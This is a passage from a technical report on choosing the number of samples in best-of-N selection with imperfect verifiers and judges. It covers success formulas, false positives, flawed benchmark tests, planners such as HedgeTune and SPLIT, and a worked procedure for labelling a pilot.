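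### The success formula

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for how often selection with an imperfect verifier succeeds. Suppose each answer to a task is right with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier accepts right answers with probability t, the true-positive rate, and wrong ones with probability f, the false-positive rate. The probability that a single draw is both right and accepted is then a = tp, and the probability that it is accepted, whether right or wrong, is s = a + f(1 − p).

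The system returns a random accepted answer. If the verifier rejects all N, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Since the answers come in random order, this has the same success rate as returning the first accepted answer. The first accepted answer is in position k and is right with probability (1 − s)^(k−1)·a. Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to N gives

success = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N).

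The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Only the first depends on N, so success rises towards a/s, the precision ceiling, as N grows.

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a is 0.27 and s is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41:

| N | Verifier accepts an answer | Returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 27% |
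| 2 | 65% | 43% |
| 4 | 88% | 58% |
| 8 | 99% | 65% |
| Limit | 100% | 66% |

A team that scored the winners with the same verifier that selected them would see only the middle column. At N = 8, the team would report near-perfect results even though about a third of the returned answers were wrong.

The ceiling can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)·(f/t)).

In the example, halving f raises the ceiling from 66% to 79%, while increasing t to 1 raises it only to 68%. Extra draws can make up for right answers that the verifier rejects, but not for wrong answers that it accepts. If f is zero and t is above zero, the ceiling is 100% on any task that the model sometimes solves.

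Iyengar also proves that false positives reduce the success rate by at most N·f, compared with the same verifier without them. With f = 0.1% and N = 10, the loss is at most one percentage point. A very accurate verifier is practically perfect at small N, and the success rate reaches its ceiling only at large N.

At N = 1, the verifier in the example makes the system slightly less accurate than the model alone, which would be right 30% of the time. This is because the verifier rejects some right answers and there is no other answer to return. Iyengar found a larger loss for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. With one attempt per task, a language-model verifier lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%. Returning a random answer when the verifier rejects everything would avoid this loss.

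For a set of tasks, one should apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Applying it to the average solve rate instead can greatly overstate the chance of success. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of attempts at problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts. Applying the formula to each problem's measured solve rate gives an average of only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

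### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Iyengar shows that as the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest score. This is the limit r(1) from the theory section, where r(u) is the share of right answers at percentile u.

This limit can be higher or lower than a/s. Here is an invented judge:

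| Grade | Share of all answers | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or lower | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 15% | 70% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% |

One system returns the answer with the highest grade and breaks ties at random. Another picks at random among answers graded 9 or 10, and returns nothing if there are none. Their success rates are:

| N | Highest grade | Random among grades 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
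| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 4 | 46% | 38% |
| 16 | 57% | 63% |
| 64 | 51% | 65% |
| Limit | 50% | 65% |

Picking the highest grade works better at small N, but its success rate peaks at N = 14 and then falls, because more and more winners have the unreliable grade of 10. On a single task, the success rate of accept-or-reject selection never falls as N grows.

In Iyengar's tests, the better selection rule depended on the benchmark. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the same combined score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection with a single judge call per answer. Labeling top-scoring answers, as in the earlier test of a second judge,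 would reveal this kind of weakness before deployment.

### When wrong answers do harm

The success formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and no answer earns 0. The average reward on a task is then

((a − c·f(1 − p))/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N).

N affects the size of this reward but not its sign. In the example, a = 0.27 and f(1 − p) = 0.14, so sampling is worthwhile only if c is below about 1.9. Every extra draw increases the average reward at c = 1 and reduces it at c = 4, where the best N is zero. If all tasks are equally hard and samples are free, more draws are therefore always good or always bad, and no finite N above zero is best.

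A mixture of easy and hard tasks changes this. The verifier usually accepts an answer to an easy task within the first few draws. Later draws affect the result only when the verifier has rejected every earlier answer. This happens mostly on hard tasks, where a large share of the accepted answers are wrong. The first few draws can therefore increase the average reward while later ones reduce it.

Stroebl and colleagues built a model of this kind with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following average rewards per task:

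| Cost of a wrong answer | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | Limit | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 0.482 | 0.524 | 0.525 | 0.522 | 0.518 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.54 | −1.07 | −1.44 | −1.67 | −2.12 | 0 |

The paper's two-type model gives a best N of at most 3, and a best N of zero for almost all models when the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one. Stroebl and colleagues also measured reward curves directly, using 200 programs per exercise in 1,000 random orders. With a penalty four times the reward, the best N was at most 5 for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, false positives became more common only slowly as N grew, and the best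 N was much larger when the penalty was small. The researchers couldn't explain this difference between models.

The numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they come from short exercises and models from 2024 or earlier. The reason for a finite best N still applies whenever wrong answers do harm and tasks differ in difficulty. Recognizing hard tasks may help more than tuning N. With a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, a system that declined every hard task would score about 0.52 per task, compared with 0.34 at the best fixed N.

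### Late acceptances and stronger models

The two-type model also predicts that an answer is more likely to be wrong if the verifier accepts it only after rejecting earlier attempts. The accepted answer is wrong 16% of the time when the verifier first accepts on attempt one, 42% on attempt two, and 58% on attempt three. The error rate rises because repeated rejections suggest that the task is hard, even though the verifier stays the same.

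Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in math problems. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers per problem, and a verifier compared each final answer with a key. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected answer. In the two groups that took longer, the verifier had rejected all the earlier attempts. Three people with mathematics PhDs then checked 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group they came from. The table shows the share of these that they judged to be false positives, along with two language models' judgments of 1,000 accepted answers per group:

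| Attempts needed | Mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors. Many of these false positives may have the right final answer, because the verifier checked only that, while Rao and colleagues also wanted sound reasoning. The percentages matter more to a tutoring service, which needs correct explanations, than to someone who needs only the final answer. The language models also found far fewer false positives than the mathematicians did, so a team that relied on the models would underestimate how common false positives are.

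Stronger models can produce more convincing wrong answers. Iyengar used HumanEval+ to identify wrong programs, then measured the share of them that the original HumanEval tests accepted. Across 17 models, this share rose almost in step with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This may be because a weak model's wrong programs often fail immediately, while a strong model's tend to fail only on unusual inputs.

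This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because they measured false positives as a share of accepted programs, whereas Iyengar measured them as a share of wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept all right programs, 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs, and 31% of the strong model's. Wrong programs then make up 12% of the weak model's accepted programs but only 3% of the strong model's. The strong model has the higher precision ceiling, even though each of its wrong programs is much more likely to pass.

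Anyone who changes the answering model should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again before keeping the old N. Adjusting the threshold can remove the effect for reward models, but a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each answering model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did.

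### Asking a judge several times

Some systems ask a language-model judge about each answer several times and accept the answer if most of the verdicts are favorable. Suppose a majority of k verdicts accepts right answers with probability T and wrong answers with probability F. The ceiling is then

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Iyengar shows that repeated calls lower this ceiling when they increase F by a larger factor than T.

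Suppose 40% of answers are right, and the judge always accepts 90% of the right answers and never accepts the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and are accepted in 75% of calls, while the others are accepted in only 5%. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. With very many calls, a majority vote accepts all the convincing wrong answers and none of the others, so F rises to 60%. T stays at 90%, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepted each right answer in 60% of calls, a majority vote over very many calls would accept them all, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in F.

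Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges, choosing one at random for each call:

| | MATH-500, 1 call | MATH-500, 9 calls | GPQA, change from 1 to 9 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% | Falls by 25% of its value |
| Right answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% | Rises by 7% of its value |

On MATH-500, nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of tasks, but the average ceiling and the success rate hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of tasks and increased the success rate by 1.2 points at N = 4 and 4.8 points at N = 64.

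A team can check which case applies by having the judge grade a few dozen labeled answers several times each. Even where repeated calls help, they use computation that could generate more answers. When Iyengar counted each call as equal to generating one answer, nine calls were never the best use of a fixed budget. The next section covers Iyengar's planner, which makes this trade-off from a small labeled sample.

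### Tests that reject correct work

When a verifier selects among samples, rejecting a right answer is usually less serious than accepting a wrong one, because drawing more samples can make up for it. Stroebl and colleagues noted that more samples can't help if the tests reject every right answer to a task, but they weren't sure whether that happens in practice. Later evidence suggests that something close to this does happen.

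OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of that benchmark's tests. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working solutions. Those flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

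Whale Alert's news summary *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that 35.5% of the audited tasks required specific function names that the instructions didn't mention. Another 18.8% tested features unrelated to the request.

Faults like these can distort a quality curve in either direction. Suppose all of a model's programs for a task are right, but only 5% use a function name that the tests require. If only the hidden tests require the name, measured success is 5% at every N. If the selecting tests require it too, measured success rises from 5% at N = 1 to 96% at N = 64, because a larger sample is more likely to include a program that uses the name. Neither curve shows how quality depends on N, since every program is right.

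Faulty tests are especially harmful on hard tasks, where a larger N might otherwise help most. If the tests reject correct solutions, the measured success rate can stay flat as N grows, and a team could choose too small an N as a result.

OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the benchmark's problems and solutions. A model that has memorized a solution may succeed on its first attempt, so the benefit of more samples will look smaller than it would on new work. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a team should check that benchmark's tests in the same way before using them to set N.

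Extended tests can be faulty too. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP+ exercises because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in how the extended tests handled very large numbers. The researchers also removed another 29 MBPP exercises and 14 HumanEval exercises because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones.

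Looking for tasks that every program fails is a quick way to find suspicious tests. It won't catch a test that rejects only some correct solutions, so people should also read a random sample of the rejected programs.

### Tasks without a test

Very few tasks have a check with no false positives. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) give Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, as an example of such a check. But Lean can't process every proof, and a proof in ordinary language must first be translated into a formal one. If the translation changes the question, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

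Programming is the most common case with a useful but imperfect check. Stroebl and colleagues point out that even here, human-written tests are rarely available for a new request. A language model can write tests, but they may accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. Tests also don't measure readability. In the same study, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones had poorer naming and fewer comments.

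Essays, summaries, medical advice, research reports and most translations have no single correct answer for a program to match. Programs can still check parts of them, such as whether a summary is short enough or a cited paper exists. Suppose 30% of a model's summaries are good, and a length check accepts all the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. The precision ceiling, which is the share of accepted summaries that are good, is only 38%, and the system comes within one percentage point of it by N = 3. The check is useful for removing obvious failures, but choosing N for the quality of the writing requires human labels or a second judge.

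## Turning a small labelled sample into a choice of N

A pilot is a small set of prompts for which a team has candidate answers, proxy scores and trusted labels. The team can use it to measure quality at several values of N and pick one, to solve an equation for the N at which quality peaks, or to fit a model of selection and compare its predictions under a budget. All three methods depend on labels for the judge's top-ranked answers, few of which appear in a random sample.

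### Reading N from a grid

The simplest method is to measure held-out quality at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Skipping the values in between matters little, and measurement error is usually a bigger problem. For the invented judge with r(u) = u − 0.5u^50, true quality peaks at 0.827 when N = 11 and is 0.820 at both N = 8 and N = 16.

The one-standard-error rule picks the smallest N whose measured quality is within one standard error of the best. Statisticians use the same rule to choose the simplest model that predicts about as well as the best one. For best-of-N, a smaller N takes less computation and relies less on the judge's most extreme scores. Here is an invented pilot with 200 prompts:

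| N | Measured success | Points below N = 32 | Standard error of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 64.5% | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 67.8% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 69.4% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 70.0% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 70.3% | – | – |
| 64 | 69.1% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The rule picks N = 16. It has to use the standard error of the paired difference. The standard error of the success rate at N = 32 is about 3 points, and using it instead would lead a team to pick N = 4, even though N = 4 is two and a half standard errors behind in the paired comparison.

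The rule also picks a smaller N when the pilot is small. With 20 prompts and the same measured scores, the standard errors would be about 3.2 times as large, and the rule would again pick N = 4. A low N from a small pilot may therefore only mean that the team had too few labels.

Gui and colleagues capped N only when the labels showed a problem. With 32 answers per prompt, they used half of the data to compare the average true score of the judge's top four answers with the average for all 32. If the top four were worse, they chose a cap on N from that half and tested it on the other. Across 70 combinations of task and judge, the only failures were in code generation.

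This check catches only severe failures. The invented judge would pass it easily, because its top eighth has an average true score of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for all answers. But the answers it selects at N = 32 have an average true score of 0.775, well below the peak.

### Solving for the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, takes pairs of proxy and true scores and works in three steps:

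1. Convert each proxy score to a percentile u, so that the true scores trace out r(u).
2. Find the N at which the slope of the quality curve is zero, by solving ∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + N ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0 numerically.
3. Round N to the nearest whole number.

With many prompts, the percentiles should come from ranking answers within each prompt. Otherwise, a mediocre answer to an easy prompt could count as one of the judge's top choices.

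For the invented judge, the slope is 1/(N + 1)² − 25/(N + 50)², as in the theory section. Bisection looks for the zero by repeatedly halving a range whose ends have slopes of opposite sign:

| N tried | Slope | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 64 | +0.2404 and −0.0017 | 1 to 64 |
| 32.5 | −0.0028 | 1 to 32.5 |
| 16.8 | −0.0024 | 1 to 16.8 |
| 8.9 | +0.0030 | 8.9 to 16.8 |
| 12.8 | −0.0011 | 8.9 to 12.8 |
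| 10.8 | +0.0004 | 10.8 to 12.8 |

Further steps lead to 11.25, which rounds to the correct answer of 11.

This calculation used the exact r(u), which a real pilot doesn't provide. Suppose r(u) is the share of answers at percentile u that are right, and people label 100 random answers. About five will be above the 95th percentile, where r(u) falls for the invented judge, but there is a 30% chance that all five are right. Then, even if the other 95 labels gave perfect averages, the estimated r(u) would rise all the way to the top percentile. The slope would never reach zero, and HedgeTune would find no upper limit on N.

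Gui and colleagues bound the error that an unlabeled top slice can cause. If two judges have the same r(u) except in the top share δ, their success rates at N differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With no labels in the top 1%, the error can reach 4 percentage points at N = 4 and 47 at N = 64. They also warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the candidate pool.

Khalaf and colleagues had true scores for thousands of answers to each prompt in their main experiments. A team with a small label budget should label extra answers from the top of the ranking. But HedgeTune weights every labeled answer equally, so the team must then average the labels within narrow percentile bands before solving the equation.

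A curve with several turning points causes a different problem, because its slope is also zero at the bottom of a trough. Khalaf and colleagues suggest Newton's method as another way to solve the equation. For r(u) = u − 1.9u² + 1.05u³ from the theory section, it returns N = 6 when it starts from N = 5. N = 6 is the trough, and quality is higher at both N = 2 and N = 64. Calculating the whole curve over a grid of N from the same labels and picking its highest point avoids this mistake, so HedgeTune has little advantage over this search for ordinary best-of-N.

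### Planning under a budget with SPLIT

SPLIT, the planner in Iyengar's study of imperfect verifiers, works within a fixed budget per task. It chooses which models to sample from and how much of the budget to use for checking answers, as well as how many answers to draw.

The pilot typically has 8 to 64 answers per task, each with a correctness label and the verifier's verdict or score. From these, SPLIT estimates:

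- how success rates vary across tasks, including tasks the model never solves;
- how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and whether these rates depend on the task;
- how strongly different models fail on the same tasks;
- how strongly repeated verifier calls repeat the same verdict.

The method combines each task's results with the pattern across all tasks, so it doesn't automatically treat a task with no successes in eight attempts as impossible. It then uses the success formula from the previous section to predict the result of every combination within the budget, and picks the one with the highest predicted result.

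Suppose 30% of answers are right, and one answer and one verifier call each cost 1 unit. A single call accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A majority of nine calls accepts 95% and 15%. If all tasks are equally hard, the predictions are:

| Budget | One call per answer | Nine calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | N = 10, 66% success | N = 2, 46% success |
| 64 | N = 32, 66% success | N = 6, 69% success |

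The larger budget is therefore best spent on fewer answers and more checking. With accept-or-reject selection, the success rate on a task never falls as N grows, so SPLIT doesn't look for a peak in the quality curve here. The budget limits N, and the planner divides that budget between generating and checking answers.

Iyengar fitted SPLIT on half the tasks in each benchmark and tested its choices on the other half. Regret is how many percentage points a choice falls below the best option in hindsight. CodeContests is a set of programming competition problems.

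| What the planner chose | SPLIT | SPLIT assuming independent errors | A fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and N, MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 1.69 | 12.35, strongest model |
| Models and N, CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.99, strongest model |
| Models and N, CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | 1.46 | 0.94, strongest model |
| N and judge calls, MATH-500 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.69, always nine calls |
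| N and judge calls, GPQA | 0.02 | 0.53 | 2.58, always one call |
| Acceptance threshold, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | – | 2.62, always 0.5 |

The strongest model did badly on MATH because a single one of its answers exceeded a small budget. With a budget of 4, SPLIT drew three answers from a smaller model and solved 36% of the tasks.

The range of 0.02 to 0.82 depends on using a suitable version of SPLIT for each problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every task had a regret of 2.36 points, while one that picked between two error models automatically had a regret of 0.56. Simple rules sometimes did slightly better. Iyengar adapted one such rule from Singhi and colleagues' work. It increases the number of answers faster than the number of verifier calls as the budget grows, and it had a regret of 0.05 on MATH-500.

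Versions that assumed independent errors had 1.2 to 4.8 times the regret of otherwise similar versions that did not. One reason is that models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, assuming independence led to a prediction that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B would raise success by 5 points. It raised success by 1.6 points, and SPLIT with correlated failures predicted 2.4.

SPLIT's forecasts were less impressive. With a simulated verifier that accepts some wrong answers, its average error was 1.9 points for forecasts up to 8,192 samples, compared with 7.6 for a simple power-law curve fitted to the pilot. With real unit tests, its advantage was only 0.4 to 0.6 points. The power law was better at forecasting how often at least one answer is correct, with an error of 2.6 points against SPLIT's 3.3.

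The power law also did better than SPLIT when the system returned the highest-scoring answer, the usual form of best-of-N. Its error on SWE-bench Verified was 1.6 points, against 3.3 for SPLIT. Iyengar tested only how well the methods forecast the results of this kind of selection, so the low regrets in the table don't show that SPLIT can choose N for a reward model whose top scores are unreliable.

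### Why ranking needs less accuracy than forecasting

SPLIT's largest forecasting error on MATH averaged 11.1 points, yet its regret was only 0.54, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. If the true success rates at N = 16 and N = 64 are 70% and 72%, forecasts of 60% and 63% are 10 and 9 points too low but still rank N = 64 higher.

Let S be the true success rate of an option and e the forecast's error, so that the forecast is S + e. The planner picks the option with the highest forecast, which means

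S(chosen) + e(chosen) ≥ S(best) + e(best).

Rearranging gives

S(best) − S(chosen) ≤ e(chosen) − e(best).

Regret can't exceed the difference between two errors, however large the errors are. In Iyengar's tests, most of the forecasting error came from one half of the tasks being harder than the other, which shifted all options in roughly the same way.

The same reasoning applies to choosing N from a grid of held-out scores. If a second judge overscores by the same amount at every N, the choice doesn't change. But the error it shares with the proxy judge usually grows with N, which can reverse the choice.

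### One N for every prompt, or a different N for each

Using the same N for every prompt wastes samples on easy ones. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) illustrate this in *ABoN* with one prompt on which 95% of answers succeed and another on which 5% do. If each prompt gets 25 answers, the hard one has a 72% chance of at least one success. If each gets 10 answers first and the remaining 30 go to whichever prompt still has no success, that chance rises to 87%.

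Raman and colleagues' method divides a shared sampling budget among a small batch of prompts. It draws a first set of answers for each prompt and uses their proxy scores to estimate that prompt's score distribution. It then repeatedly assigns the next sample to the prompt with the largest expected increase in its top score. In the main experiments, each batch had five prompts and an average of 120 answers per prompt, 90 of them in the first stage. The total of the winners' proxy scores was higher than with equal allocation in about 54–62% of trials for typical batches, depending on the models. They also found the method competitive with equal allocations that used 20% more samples.

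However, the method uses the proxy score both to allocate samples and to measure success. Suppose the proxy scores for prompt A have a standard deviation of 1, all from real differences in quality, and those for prompt B have a standard deviation of 2, all from judge error. In the normal model, extra samples increase the top proxy score twice as much for B as for A, so the method gives B more samples, even though extra samples improve only A's answers.

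Later stopping rules decide when to stop on a single prompt. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch and measure how long it takes. They draw a second batch only if the expected improvement is worth the extra computation and waiting time. They measure improvement in percentiles, which makes the rule easier to reuse across judges. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, then n more answers raise the expected top percentile by

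(1 − u) − (1 − u^(n+1))/(n + 1).

Eight more answers raise the best result by 3.2 percentile points when the best so far is at the 90th percentile, but by only 0.3 points when it is at the 97th. Jacobson and colleagues also describe LAND, which learns typical score distributions from earlier prompts, and a 2024 method by Manvi and colleagues in which the model predicts whether another attempt would do better.

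| Method | When it draws more | How its tests measure success |
|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | Top proxy score should rise more than on other prompts | Proxy score |
| Kalayci and colleagues | No proxy score has reached a threshold | Proxy score |
| Jacobson and colleagues | Proxy percentile should rise by more than the cost | Proxy percentile |
| Iyengar | The verifier has accepted nothing yet | Correctness |

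Converting scores to percentiles doesn't solve the original problem, because the judge still determines the ranking. Suppose a system using the invented judge returns the first answer above some percentile threshold. With the cost of 0.005 per answer from the first section, the threshold is 0.90, and the returned answers have an average true score of 0.85. If the cost falls to 0.00005, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the average true score falls to 0.60.

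A system can still use proxy scores to decide when to stop if the team sets the threshold using trusted labels. For the invented judge, a threshold at the 86th percentile gives an average true score of 0.860 with an average of seven draws. This beats the best fixed N, which scores 0.827 with 11 draws, because the system often stops at a good answer before it draws one that the judge overrates. The team can test several thresholds on the pilot the same way it tests values of N.

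There is some evidence that adaptive stopping also works when scored by correctness. Iyengar's simulated systems stopped at the first accepted program and used the leftover budget on unsolved tasks, which improved success on CodeContests by 0.56 points over a fixed plan with the same total budget. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a model to score how well an answer explains the reasoning that led to it, and tested it for picking answers and deciding when to stop. When picking answers to a number puzzle, it was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting.

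A single N is still the more sensible default for a small pilot. Choosing a separate N for each of two prompt types leaves about half the labels for each choice, and the apparent difference between the types may be noise.

### Softening the selection

If the system already draws 64 answers, the team can reduce overoptimization by selecting less strictly among them. In soft best-of-N, described in the theory section, lowering β raises the temperature, 1/β, and makes the choice more random.

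Best-of-Poisson, from Khalaf and colleagues, varies the number of answers instead. For each prompt, it draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the top-ranked one. The average number of answers is μ + 1, so a team can set an average of 1.5 or 12.4, whereas a fixed N must be a whole number.

If the scores are percentiles and the pool is very large, soft best-of-N is equivalent to best-of-N with N drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean β, redrawing any zeros. Best-of-Poisson differs only in adding one guaranteed answer to the Poisson draw instead of redrawing zeros. Khalaf and colleagues show that, for a given average proxy percentile, Best-of-Poisson's distance from the model's ordinary answers is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible.

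Under these conditions, the quality of either method is a weighted average of the quality curve at different N. It therefore can't exceed the curve's peak:

| Selection on the invented judge | Best setting | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 11 | 0.827 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 11.4, or 12.4 answers on average | 0.822 |
| Soft best-of-N, very large pool | β = 12.5 | 0.821 |
| Best-of-N, no softening | N = 64 | 0.704 |

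Soft selection is very useful if N can't be reduced, but it offers little otherwise. The 10% gain that Khalaf and colleagues measured with a damaged judge is relative to ordinary best-of-N at the same large N, not at the N where best-of-N performs best. The threshold rule above can beat best-of-N even at that best N because it treats all answers above the threshold equally.

Neither β nor μ can be set from proxy scores, because the proxy score keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Choosing them requires the same trusted labels as choosing N. If every increase in N harms quality, the value chosen using the labels should be β = 0 or μ = 0, which is the same as generating a single answer.

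Soft best-of-N may need more labels, since it often returns answers that aren't top-ranked. At β = 12.5 with 64 answers and percentile scores, it selects one of the top ten only about 85% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues report that HedgeTune is numerically unstable for soft best-of-N, so testing a grid of β values is safer.

### A worked procedure

Suppose a company wants to use best-of-N for customer support answers. It has 1,000 typical prompts, a selection judge A, a second judge B from another developer, and a budget for about 2,700 expert labels. It can afford at most N = 32 in deployment. The results below are invented.

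1. **Fix the rule.** Before seeing any results, the team decides to test N = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and to pick the smallest N within one standard error of the best.
2. **Split the prompts.** The team randomly assigns 500 prompts to each half and keeps prompts from the same customer together.
3. **Build the pools.** The model writes 128 answers per prompt with its deployment settings. Judge A scores them all. The pool is four times the largest N under consideration.
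4. **Get B's curve.** B scores all the answers in the first half, and the all-subsets formula gives its average score for A's winners at each N.
5. **Label the winners.** Taking each prompt's answers in the order the model wrote them, the team finds A's winner at each N. This gives an average of 3.5 distinct winners per prompt, or about 1,750 labels. The experts don't see the scores or the values of N.
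6. **Choose N.** The team applies its rule to the expert labels.
7. **Check the choice.** On the second half, experts label the winners at N = 1 and at the chosen N.

The first half gives these results:

| N | B's acceptance rate | Experts' acceptance rate | Points below N = 8, experts | Standard error of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 58.0% | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 71% | 62.6% | 4.0 | 2.2 |
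| 4 | 75% | 65.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 78% | 66.6% | – | – |
| 16 | 81% | 66.2% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 83% | 63.8% | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The rule picks N = 4. B's scores can also reduce the noise in the expert results. At each N, the team compares B's average score for the labeled winners with its average over all subsets of the same pools. A higher average for the labeled winners suggests that those answers were better than usual by chance, and the tuned correction from the section on human labels adjusts for this.

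On the second half, labeling the winners at N = 1 and N = 4 takes about 875 labels, because the two winners are the same response for a quarter of the prompts. The experts accept 57.6% at N = 1 and 63.9% at N = 4, a gain of 6.3 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 11.1. The company can report a success rate of about 64% and be fairly confident that selection helps, but it can't claim that N = 4 is better than N = 8.

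If the second half had shown no gain, the company should have returned to a single answer or collected more prompts. Trying other values of N on the second half until one showed a gain would have brought back the upward bias that the split was meant to prevent.

### When the second judge rises and the labels fall

In this example, B's acceptance rate rises by 5 points from N = 8 to N = 32, while the experts' rate falls by 2.8 points. The fall in the experts' rate is only 1.4 standard errors, so it may be noise. But B overrates the winners by 11.4 points at N = 8 and by 19.2 points at N = 32, so the team shouldn't use B's rise as a reason to increase N.

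The team should follow the labels rather than average the two curves, which would put half of B's error into the result. It should then read some of the answers that B accepted and the experts rejected at N = 32. If those answers share a fault, such as inventing a refund policy, the team can improve judge A and measure the curve again. If B was right and the experts missed something, the team needs to correct the labels first.

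### When no trusted label exists

Finding the best N requires trusted labels. Some methods adjust selection using only the distribution of proxy scores. Gui and colleagues cite one such method, Best-of-Tails, which estimates how quickly the highest scores thin out. But a long tail of high scores can come from a few excellent answers or a few large judge errors, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two.

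A small N limits the damage that even the worst possible judge can do. If the model writes a certain kind of harmful answer 0.1% of the time, best-of-4 returns it at most about 0.4% of the time, and best-of-64 at most about 6%. A team without labels could reasonably start at N = 2 or 4 and lower N if a second judge's scores fall.

However, it is often possible to get a few labels. The winners at N = 1 and N = 4 differ on about 75 of 100 prompts, so a knowledgeable person could compare all those pairs in a few days. Those comparisons would be enough to reveal a serious failure but not to choose between N = 4 and N = 8.

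### When to measure again

The best N belongs to a particular combination of answering model, selection judge and prompts. A change to one part doesn't always mean starting over:

| What changed | What the team can keep | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Selection judge or its instructions | Prompts, answers and existing labels | Proxy scores, and labels for new winners |
| Answering model or its settings | Prompts | Answers, scores and labels |
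| Second judge | Answers, proxy scores and labels | The second judge's scores |
| Type of prompt | Results for prompt types still in use | A pilot for the new types |
| Cost of generating answers | The whole quality curve | Only the choice of N |

A new answering model needs a new pilot even if it is better, because its wrong answers may be harder for the judge to catch. Iyengar also tried to predict the success of a pool of coding systems from a small pilot of its oldest members, and every forecasting method produced estimates that were far too low.

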